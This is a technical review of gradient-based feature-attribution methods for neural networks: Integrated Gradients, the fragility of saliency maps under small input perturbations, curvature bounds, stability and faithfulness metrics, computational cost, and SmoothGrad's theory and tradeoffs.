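# Robustness and computational cost of smoothed feature-attribution methods for neural networks

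## Attribution maps, why they are unstable, and how their cost is counted

A feature-attribution method scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) contributed to a single prediction of a trained model. The list of scores is called an attribution map. For image classifiers, people usually draw it as a heat map over the picture and call it a saliency map. In one early application, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) mapped the predictions of a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The high scores fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, and a specialist could use such a map when deciding a borderline grade.

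Attribution maps can differ greatly between two photographs that look identical and that the network classifies identically. Researchers have tried to fix this instability by averaging maps over noisy copies of the input, by changing the inputs at which they take gradients, and by training the network differently. All but a few of these methods require extra computation, and a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful. Comparing the methods requires knowing what the maps compute, what causes the instability, and what the stability and faithfulness scores measure.

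### The input gradient and Integrated Gradients

Let f(x) be the output being explained, usually the network's score for its predicted class, and let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the input. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient ∇f(x). Its i-th entry, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the others stay fixed. One forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the derivatives produce all n entries.

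The gradient can be zero for a feature that has changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and the map assigns no attribution to the only feature, even though increasing that feature from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

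Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that the same authors proposed, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along a whole path. The user picks a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images this is often a black picture and for text a vector of zeros. IG then follows the straight line from b to x and computes

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

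In the example, with b = 0 and x = 2, the gradient equals 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. On a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software computes the gradient at K evenly spaced points on the line and averages the results.

IG attributions depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½. From (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. Neither map is wrong, since each is measured against a different baseline.

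The straight line is also a choice, since any smooth path γ from baseline to input defines a path method, with scores ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂γᵢ)(dγᵢ/dα) dα. For f = x₁x₂ with the baseline still at (0, 0), a path could raise x₁ to 1 before changing x₂. The output stays at zero while x₁ changes because x₂ is zero, so the first feature gets a score of zero and the second gets the entire change in output.

### The axioms

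Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that an attribution should have and used them to choose among such methods. Later methods satisfy only some of these properties.

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- Sensitivity (a): if input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Completeness implies this.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
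- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function for every input get the same map, however different their internal wiring.
- Linearity: the map of a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

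The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity (a), as the one-variable network showed. Path methods satisfy every listed property except symmetry, and a theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path methods satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b), implementation invariance and linearity together. The straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry in every case. This uniqueness does not extend to averages over several paths, which can also be symmetric. The Shapley value from game theory is one such average. None of the axioms concerns how the map changes when the input changes slightly.

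### The fragility finding

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (posted in 2017, published at AAAI in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou looked for a perturbation δ that changed an image's attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted label or moving any pixel value by more than a limit ε. Their attack computed the direction in which each pixel should move to disturb the map most, moved every pixel by 0.5 in that direction, and clipped the total change to ε. It repeated this 300 times and, from the images that still had the original label, kept the one with the most altered map.

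They ran the attack on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a small pretrained network called SqueezeNet, using three attribution methods: the plain gradient, IG with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the layers by fixed rules. With ε = 8, a change that people do not notice, the maps highlighted places no viewer would consider relevant. In a picture of a trailer truck, a targeted version of the attack shifted the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. IG was the hardest of the three to attack, but the attack still worked on it.

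Random noise also changed which pixels scored highest. When each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. An overlap of nearly 30% is still far above chance, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a 224 × 224 picture. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise shifted local patches but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, whereas the deliberate attacks moved the whole centre of mass.

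They also attributed the instability to the network rather than to the attribution method. The gradient is correct at both the original and the perturbed image, but the network's sensitivity differs between them. One remedy is therefore to report something less local than the gradient, and the other is to change the network.

The finding has held up. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, call the fragility of gradient-based maps "well documented" and measure it again on newer networks. Their score is essentially the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1, so it runs from 0 to 2, with a penalty if the attack disturbs the model's output. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained without any countermeasure on a ten-class subset of ImageNet scored 0.61 on average, a turn of roughly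 35 degrees ignoring the penalty. A vision transformer trained on the same data scored 0.11, or about 6 degrees. The size of the problem therefore depends a good deal on the network, and the SqueezeNet figures do not apply to every model.

### Why the maps move: curvature

For a small perturbation δ, calculus gives the change in the gradient as

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ ∇²f(x) δ,

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. It measures the input curvature of the model, that is, how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. A linear model has no curvature, and its gradient is the same everywhere.

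The smallest model with any curvature has a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), with a weight vector w and a smooth activation function H. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive an exact bound for it. The chain rule gives ∇f(x) = H′(w·x) w. The two gradients therefore differ by

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ = |H′(w·x + w·δ) − H′(w·x)| ‖w‖.

By the mean-value theorem the difference between the two slopes is at most sup|H″| × |w·δ|, where sup|H″| is the largest second derivative of the activation function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖. Putting these together,

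‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ sup|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖δ‖.

A map of this kind can change quickly only if the activation bends sharply or the weights are large. Training methods that lower curvature act on these two factors.

The length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, depends on the dimension of the input. If each of n input values changes by ε, the length is ε√n, even if the change is invisible. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the length is about 388ε. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point with the worst perturbation, which moves each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. Then w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with n even when the length of w stays fixed. Consistent with this, they found the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

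In the one-layer model, the gradient always points along w, so a perturbation can stretch or shrink the map but cannot reorder the scores as long as the slope H′ stays positive. Reordering requires at least two units. With f(x) = H(u·x) + H(v·x), the gradient is a mixture of u and v, and a perturbation that lowers the first slope and raises the second shifts attribution from the features in u to those in v. In the one-layer model, the worst direction for the map is also the worst direction for the prediction. In deeper networks these directions differ, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed by measuring the angle between them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so a model's map can be easy to change even when its prediction is robust.

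For IG on the one-layer model, Bhusal and colleagues obtain

‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (sup|H′| ‖w‖ + ½ sup|H″| ‖w‖² ‖x − b‖) × ‖δ‖.

The first term arises because IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so even a linear model's IG scores shift in proportion to any change in the input. The second term has a factor of ½ because moving the endpoint by δ moves the path's midpoint by half as much and the baseline not at all, so the gradients near the baseline hardly change. The two bounds do not show that IG is steadier than the gradient, since the maps have different units and ‖x − b‖ can be large.

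Both derivations assume a smooth activation function, but ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so a perturbation that crosses no kink does not change the gradient. In the one-layer model, however, even a tiny perturbation that crosses the kink changes the gradient by the norm of w. No finite number can therefore serve as sup|H″|, and the bound becomes vacuous. Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU with a parameter β that controls how sharply it bends. Its largest second derivative is β/4, which grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU.

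A ReLU network is thus piecewise linear, with a gradient that is constant on each piece and jumps at the borders. Ghorbani and colleagues locate the fragile inputs near those borders. In a large network, even a tiny change to the input is likely to cross many borders, and the many small jumps in the gradient can add up to something much like ordinary curvature. The smooth analysis is therefore still a useful guide to ReLU networks, although it does not strictly cover them. The attack needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Ghorbani and colleagues computed the direction of each step on a softplus copy. The images they found also distorted the original network's maps.

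### Stability, adversarial robustness and faithfulness

"Robust" and "reliable" can refer to three different properties of an attribution map. Stability is how little the map changes under small random changes to the input that don't change the prediction. Adversarial robustness of an attribution is how little the map changes under the worst input change within a set limit. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model uses.

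A method can do well under random noise and still fail under attack, because in high dimensions the worst perturbation has a much larger effect than a typical random one of the same size. In the one-layer model with n equal weights and ‖w‖ = 1, moving each pixel by ±ε at random typically changes w·x by about ε, since most of the movements cancel. The worst perturbation of the same size changes it by ε√n, which is 388 times as much for the colour image above.

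Write φ(x) for the attribution map. The plainest measure of change is max sensitivity,

MaxSens(x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Max sensitivity measures the stability of an attribution map and is unrelated to the sensitivity axioms. In practice, an evaluator draws random perturbations of the input and takes the largest resulting change in the map, which is only a lower limit on the change an attacker could cause. It also depends on the map's units. Dividing every score by ten divides max sensitivity by ten without making the map more stable, so a fair comparison requires scaling the maps first.

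Relative input stability (RIS) removes the units by working with proportions:

RIS(x) = max over δ of ‖(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖ ÷ max(‖δ / x‖, c).

The divisions by φ(x) and x are elementwise, the maximum is taken over perturbations that keep the predicted label, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower RIS means a more stable attribution map. The weakness of RIS is that a feature with a score close to zero can contribute a very large relative change to the numerator even when the change is invisible on the map.

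Relative output stability has the same numerator but divides by the change in the model's output scores. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about stability. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) made gradient maps more similar to one another under noise but worsened their relative output stability from 11.03 to 13.12. The training also made the maps sparser, with more scores near zero, so the division by φ(x) may account for part of that result.

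Top-k intersection ignores the sizes of the scores. If T(x) is the set of the k features with the highest scores, it is

|T(x) ∩ T(x + δ)| / k,

and 1 means that the same features stay on top. It suits a reader who looks only at the brightest spots, but it counts a pixel whose neighbour has overtaken it as a complete loss.

Faithfulness needs a different test, which runs the model on altered inputs. In a deletion test, the evaluator replaces features with a neutral value such as black or a blur, a few at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records the model's output for the original class after each step. If the map has found what the model relies on, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scored features first, so a fast rise and a large area are good. Both tests use the order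 of the scores but not their magnitudes.

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because an image with pixels removed is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's output may drop for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that could distinguish a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the altered images, so they turned to axioms. Newer tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bhusal and colleagues, for instance, use a test called ROAD, which fills the removed pixels with noisy values interpolated from the rest of the image.

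### The constant map

A method that returns the same attribution scores for every input has a max sensitivity of 0, an RIS of 0 and a top-k intersection of 1, and no attack can change its output. It beats every serious method on every stability measure, even though its scores contain no information about the prediction. A deletion test reveals this flaw because the method ranks pixels for removal in an order that doesn't depend on the image.

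Completeness rules out a constant map, but it allows a map that gives every feature the same score, (f(x) − f(b))/n. These scores add up to the right total, and they also satisfy symmetry, linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (a). They are as stable as the output itself, but they don't distinguish one feature from another. They fail only sensitivity (b), because features that don't affect the output get the same score as the rest.

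Something close to this happens in real experiments. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU functions in a trained ResNet-50 with softplus, without retraining it. The sensitivity of the maps to attack fell from 0.61 to 0.00, the best result of the seven methods they compared on that network, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is the level of random guessing with ten classes. A stability score should therefore be reported with a faithfulness score and, where the method alters the model, with the model's accuracy.

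### Counting the cost

From here on, this report measures computation in gradient evaluations. One evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through the model for one input. A plain gradient map takes one evaluation, and IG with K steps takes K. Averaging plain gradients over S noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, takes S evaluations, and averaging IG over S noisy copies takes S × K. With S = K = 50, one explanation takes 2,500 evaluations. Running them in batches on a graphics processor shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

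The required K depends on the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly non-linear translation model. Completeness provides a check that takes little computation, which is to compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b) and increase K if the gap is too wide.

K = 1 is enough for one class of networks. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) remove the constant (bias) term from every layer of a ReLU network, so that doubling the input doubles the output. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from the zero baseline to the input, and IG reduces exactly to xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This saves computation, but because the integral averages identical gradients, IG smooths no more than a single gradient does.

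Measuring stability multiplies these figures. Estimating max sensitivity from 50 perturbations requires 51 maps, so a method that uses 2,500 gradient evaluations per map needs 127,500 per image.

All of this computation is repeated for every prediction the user wants explained. Methods that change the training add their extra computation once, during training, but the amount can be large. Hesse and colleagues cite a report by Liu and Avci that putting IG into the training loss made training thirty times slower. After training, each map may need only a few evaluations.

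Whether adversarial training or smoothing takes less computation depends on how many explanations the model will have to supply. Bhusal and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 network for 70,000 steps on batches of 128 images, which is 8.96 million gradient evaluations, counting a backward pass to the weights the same as one to the input. Their adversarial training takes 40 steps to search for an adversarial perturbation of each image before every update, which adds 40 × 8.96 million = 358.4 million evaluations. If IG with 50 steps on the adversarially trained network is as stable as IG averaged over 50 noisy inputs on the ordinary one, each explanation takes 50 evaluations instead of 2,500. Saving 2,450 evaluations per explanation offsets the extra training after 358.4 million / 2,450 ≈ 146,000 explanations. A web service that explains 10,000 decisions a day would reach that number in about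 two weeks, and a clinic that explains 100 scans a day would take about four years.

Training with an explicit curvature penalty is a lighter intervention. Mehrpanah and colleagues put its computation at about four times that of ordinary training. On the same CIFAR-10 schedule, this adds about 27 million evaluations and lowers the break-even point to about 11,000 explanations.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two maps are equally stable, which has to be tested for each pair of methods. It also leaves out the effect of adversarial training on the model. In experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%, whereas averaging over noise does not change the model's predictions.

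## Averaging gradients over noisy inputs (SmoothGrad)

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever the input crosses a kink in the network's function, and most photographs lie close to many kinks. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) plotted the effect on a single pixel. They moved a photograph a short distance through input space in a random direction. The first and last pictures looked identical, and the network classified every picture in between correctly, but the pixel's partial derivatives for red, green and blue still varied widely, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. They concluded that the gradient at one point is less meaningful than the average gradient over nearby inputs, which SmoothGrad estimates.

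### The procedure and its two settings

SmoothGrad makes S copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, computes the input gradient at each copy, and averages the results:

SG(x) = (1/S) × Σₛ ∇f(x + εₛ), where each εₛ is an independent draw from N(0, σ²I).

SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and takes S gradient evaluations per map. Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as σ divided by the range of the pixel values. On the image classifier Inception v3, noise of 10 to 20% gave clear maps that kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples. They judged these results by eye because there is no true map to compare with. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or IG, and the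 improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background.

These noise levels are large, with a σ of about 25 to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues' attack changed no pixel by more than 8.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the model's average output over the noise. This function is f convolved with a Gaussian. The same operation blurs a photograph, but here it acts on the space of possible inputs and not across the picture. The noise doesn't depend on x, so the derivative can move outside the average:

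E[SG(x)] = E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x).

A Gaussian draw lands exactly on a kink with probability zero, so kinks do not affect the average. As the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad therefore converges to the gradient of the blurred model f_σ.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use a result called Stein's lemma to write the same map without any derivative of f:

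∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

This is the covariance of the noise with the output divided by the variance of the noise, which is the slope of a linear regression of the output on the noisy inputs. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits regressions of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a version of LIME for continuous features converges to the same map as SmoothGrad.

Applying the lemma to ∇f instead of f gives the Hessian of the blurred model:

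∇²f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε) εᵀ] / σ².

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives of f, which exist almost everywhere in a ReLU network and have a finite maximum length G. In any one direction the average size of the noise is σ√(2/π). Putting these together,

‖∇f_σ(x + δ) − ∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π) × (G/σ) × ‖δ‖ ≈ 0.80 × G‖δ‖/σ.

So f_σ has bounded curvature even though f does not. Agarwal and colleagues state this result with a constant of 0.5, which is too small because for f(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the smoothed gradient has a slope of 0.80/σ at zero. They are still right that the bound falls as the noise grows and does not include the number of input features.

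The number of features still matters through ‖δ‖. For example, with σ = 0.15 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 has length about 12.2, so the bound allows a change of about 65G. The bound is vacuous here, because two vectors of length at most G can't differ by more than 2G. It becomes informative only when the perturbation moves each value by less than about a quarter of a grey level. The noise vector is much longer than the perturbation, at about 58, but its standard deviation along any single direction is only 0.15, and an attacker can choose the direction.

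Smoothing also does little for features with a zero gradient. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero although the feature raised the output by 1. With σ = 0.2, a noisy copy reaches the sloping part of the function only if it falls at least five standard deviations below the mean, so the smoothed score is still practically zero. This is a reason to average IG maps instead of plain gradients, which takes S × K evaluations.

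### Sampling error

For f(x) = max(0, x), the plain gradient is 0 at x = −0.01 and 1 at x = 0.01. With σ = 0.2, the smoothed gradient is the probability that x + ε is positive, which rises by only 0.04 between the same two points, from 0.48 to 0.52.

That is the expected value, but an actual SmoothGrad map averages S draws, each of which is 0 or 1 in this example. At the kink the two outcomes are equally likely, so one draw has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average has a standard error of 0.5/√S. With 50 samples this is about 0.07, larger than the change of 0.04, so two maps of the same input typically differ by more than the two inputs' true maps do. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples, which requires as many gradient evaluations as averaging a 50-step IG over 50 noisy copies.

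| Gradient evaluations per map | Standard error of one map | Standard error of the change, fresh noise | Standard error of the change, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

In the last column, the user draws the noise once and reuses it for both inputs, so the same input always gets the same scores. Reusing the noise also cancels much of the error when the user compares two nearby inputs, because only the draws that land within 0.01 of zero contribute to the difference.

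Reusing the same noise draws doesn't remove the sampling error in each map. If 50 draws give 0.58 at the kink, where the true value is 0.50, every run with those draws gives 0.58, and another set of draws gives a different value. Reuse doesn't bound the curvature of the sampled map either. The average of 50 shifted copies of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with up to 50 times as many kinks and gradient jumps one-fiftieth as large. In the example, the estimated gradient climbs in steps of 0.02. In about 13% of cases, no step falls between −0.01 and 0.01, so the estimated change is exactly zero. An attacker who knows the draws can search for a small perturbation that crosses many steps at once.

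The root-mean-square length of the error in the whole map is at most G/√S, whatever the number of features. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that holds with a chosen probability. Under their bound, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples needed, and that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For the regression version, their bound grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than the regression. Both converged faster with smaller noise, since nearby copies have more similar gradients. More noise lowers the curvature of f_σ but tends to require more samples to estimate its gradient.

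Sampling error also affects stability scores. If an evaluator draws fresh noise for every map and records the largest change among 50 perturbations, the score partly reflects the most extreme noise draw. Using the same noise for every map avoids this, but the score is then specific to that set of draws.

### When smoothing also improves faithfulness

A steadier map could simply be a vaguer one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give conditions under which smoothing improves both stability and faithfulness. Their measure of faithfulness, infidelity, tests a map φ against substantial changes I to the input:

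INFD(φ, x) = E[(I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The first term, I·φ(x), is the drop in output that the map predicts when the user subtracts I from the input, and the term in inner brackets is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. The result depends on the choice of I, which can be the difference between the image and a noisy baseline, or a square patch to remove.

A two-feature example from the same paper shows how averaging can help. The gradient of the function alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) each time the difference between the features a and b crosses a whole number. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), so b gets no attribution. At b = 12.1 it is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. For this increase in b, the first gradient predicts no change in the output, the second predicts a change of 4, and their average, (½, ½), predicts the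 correct change of 2. An average over a wide range of inputs is close to (½, ½) everywhere.

The general result covers any smoothed map φₖ(x) = E[φ(z)], where z is a random neighbour of x with a distribution k centred on x. A Gaussian k gives SmoothGrad. For stability, the theorem is

MaxSens(φₖ, x) ≤ E[MaxSens(φ, z)].

The smoothed map is at most as sensitive as the original map is on average in the neighbourhood, but it can be more sensitive than the original at individual inputs. For max(0, x) at x = 0.1, changing the input by up to 0.01 leaves the plain gradient at 1 but changes the smoothed gradient with σ = 0.2 by up to about 0.018, because smoothing spreads the gradient's jump at 0 over nearby inputs.

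The theorem on infidelity needs two constants. Write r(z) = f(z) − f(z − I) for the model's actual response at z, and e(z) = I·φ(z) − r(x) for the error made when the map at the neighbour z is used to predict the response at x. Then, taking the maximum over all inputs x,

C₁ = max E[(r(z) − r(x))²] / E[e(z)²] and C₂ = max E_I[(E_z[e(z)])²] / E[e(z)²],

where E_z averages over neighbours, E_I averages over changes, and E without a subscript averages over both. C₁ is small if the model responds in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood while the maps disagree. C₂ is never above 1, and it is small if the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel, as they do in the two-feature example. The theorem states that

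INFD(φₖ, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × E[INFD(φ, z)].

Yeh and colleagues require C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the denominator in their inequality, 1 − 2√C₁, is zero at C₁ = ¼ and negative above it, so the inequality as printed makes sense only below ¼. Applying the triangle inequality to the same quantities changes the denominator to (1 − √C₁)², which works for any C₁ below 1. With this change and C₁ = 0.04, smoothing lowers infidelity relative to the neighbourhood average whenever C₂ is below 0.64.

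Both constants are maxima over all inputs, which nobody can compute for a real network. The theorem explains how smoothing can help, but we can't use it to confirm that smoothing has helped on a given image. The right-hand side is also the average infidelity in the neighbourhood, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the infidelity at x.

They tested the idea on 50 images per dataset. They averaged 200 maps with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel and measured sensitivity with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They scaled the maps to length 1 before comparing sensitivities. In the table, all maps except those for MNIST (handwritten digits) are multiplied by the input.

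| Dataset and method | Max sensitivity, plain → smoothed | Infidelity, plain → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, IG | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, IG | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing makes no score worse, but it greatly improves faithfulness only on the digit images. On ImageNet, it halves sensitivity and leaves infidelity almost unchanged. It does not make the gradient maps on CIFAR-10 more stable.

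Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people learn more from the smoothed maps. They trained one model to classify pictures of birds and frogs using only the image and another using only a caption beside it. Sixteen participants saw the maps and guessed whether the model relied on the image or the caption. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, which is chance. Their accuracy was 88% with maps that the researchers had optimised for low infidelity on this distinction. The study was small, but it provides no evidence that smoothing made the gradient maps more informative to people.

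### The smooth-surrogate objection

Smilkov and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the visual noise in a plain gradient map was meaningless or showed that the network really relies on scattered pixels. If the network does rely on them, SmoothGrad hides this, because it explains the smoothed function f_σ rather than the deployed network f.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, analyse SmoothGrad in terms of frequencies. They treat f as a sum of waves over the input space, where high frequencies correspond to sharp changes in the output. Taking the gradient multiplies a wave of frequency ω by ω, which amplifies the sharp changes. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which suppresses them. The combined factor peaks at ω = 1/σ, so the noise level determines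 the scale of variation that the map shows.

Their measure of what is lost, the explanation gap, is the squared difference between the gradients of the model f and its surrogate f̃, added up over the inputs:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

A plain gradient map has a gap of zero by definition. For max(0, x) and its blurred version, the gap integrated over all x is about 0.23σ, and the largest curvature of the blurred function is about 0.40/σ. Doubling the noise level σ therefore doubles the gap and halves the curvature.

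Most explanation methods don't give access to their surrogate, so the experiments use a stand-in. The researchers replace the scores in each map by their ranks, split the map into coarse and fine spatial patterns with a Fourier transform, and compute the average spatial frequency. A grainy map has a high value. The estimated gap is the absolute difference between the value for the method's map and the value for the plain gradient map. Averaged over 1,000 images, with all values multiplied by 10,000, the results for SmoothGrad were:

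| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with softplus, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

On the small ReLU network, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SmoothGrad had the largest gap of the seven methods. IG's gap was 0.007. The plain gradient maps of the network trained with softplus had no gap and were smoother than SmoothGrad's maps on the ReLU network. The researchers stopped training both networks at 60% validation accuracy to make the comparison fair, so the most striking contrast comes from two weak classifiers. The gap was much smaller on the pretrained ResNet-50, and on the transformer SmoothGrad hardly changed the map's average frequency.

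The stand-in is a weak measure of faithfulness because it ignores position. Shifting every highlight to another part of the picture would barely change the average frequency, and therefore the estimated gap. An explanation that highlights the wrong object should not get a perfect score, though Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance to shifts as an advantage. Even the exact gap treats the plain gradient as correct, including where that gradient is zero for a feature that raised the output.

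The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they test different things. The explanation gap tests whether a map describes the model's response to infinitesimal changes, and any smoothing makes that description less accurate. Infidelity tests whether the map predicts the response to substantial changes, for which an average can be more accurate than the exact local slope. Someone investigating whether a classifier depends on a few isolated pixels therefore has good reason to avoid SmoothGrad, but the objection is weaker for someone who wants to know which regions matter under changes of about the size of the noise.

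SmoothGrad already runs the model on every noisy copy, so users can check the surrogate with almost no extra computation by averaging the outputs to estimate f_σ(x) and comparing the result with f(x). If the network assigns many of the noisy copies to another class, the map explains behaviour that differs from the prediction in question. For averaged IG, the discrepancy appears in the scores. They add up to the average output on the noisy copies minus f(b), so they satisfy completeness for f_σ(x) rather than f(x). The objection no longer applies if the user deploys the noise-averaged model, since SmoothGrad estimates that model's gradient.

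### Choosing the noise level

When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity fell throughout, while infidelity fell and then rose. Choosing the noise level by stability alone would therefore always favour the largest value, even though the map describes the model less well once infidelity starts to rise. Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution among the assumptions a study should report with its maps. For SmoothGrad, this means reporting at least σ and S.

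Noise can also push features out of their valid range. On a scale of 0 to 1, half the draws for a completely black pixel are negative, whatever σ is. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, the share of invalid values would be about 0.8σ, or 12% at σ = 0.15. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measured a share of up to 12.62% and attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these samples. Its method adapts the noise to reduce invalid values. But if σ depends on the input, the derivative of the average output includes the change in σ, so the averaged gradient is no longer exactly the gradient of a blurred model, and the curvature bound above no longer applies as it stands.

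Adding noise during training would require no extra evaluations at explanation time. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps look cleaner, and that combining it with SmoothGrad made them look cleaner still. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that Gaussian noise in training had a negligible effect on the fine spatial patterns of the gradient. The benefit is uncertain because the two studies used different networks, and Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps visually while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured frequencies.

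### Variants and cheaper substitutes

Some variants add noise to the network's weights. NoiseGrad averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the model, and FusionGrad perturbs both the weights and the input. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups them with SmoothGrad as methods that add noise to reduce noise. Neither variant saves computation, and FusionGrad takes N × S gradient evaluations for N sets of weights and S noisy inputs. Their explanations are also less specific to the deployed model, because the average includes gradients from networks with different weights.

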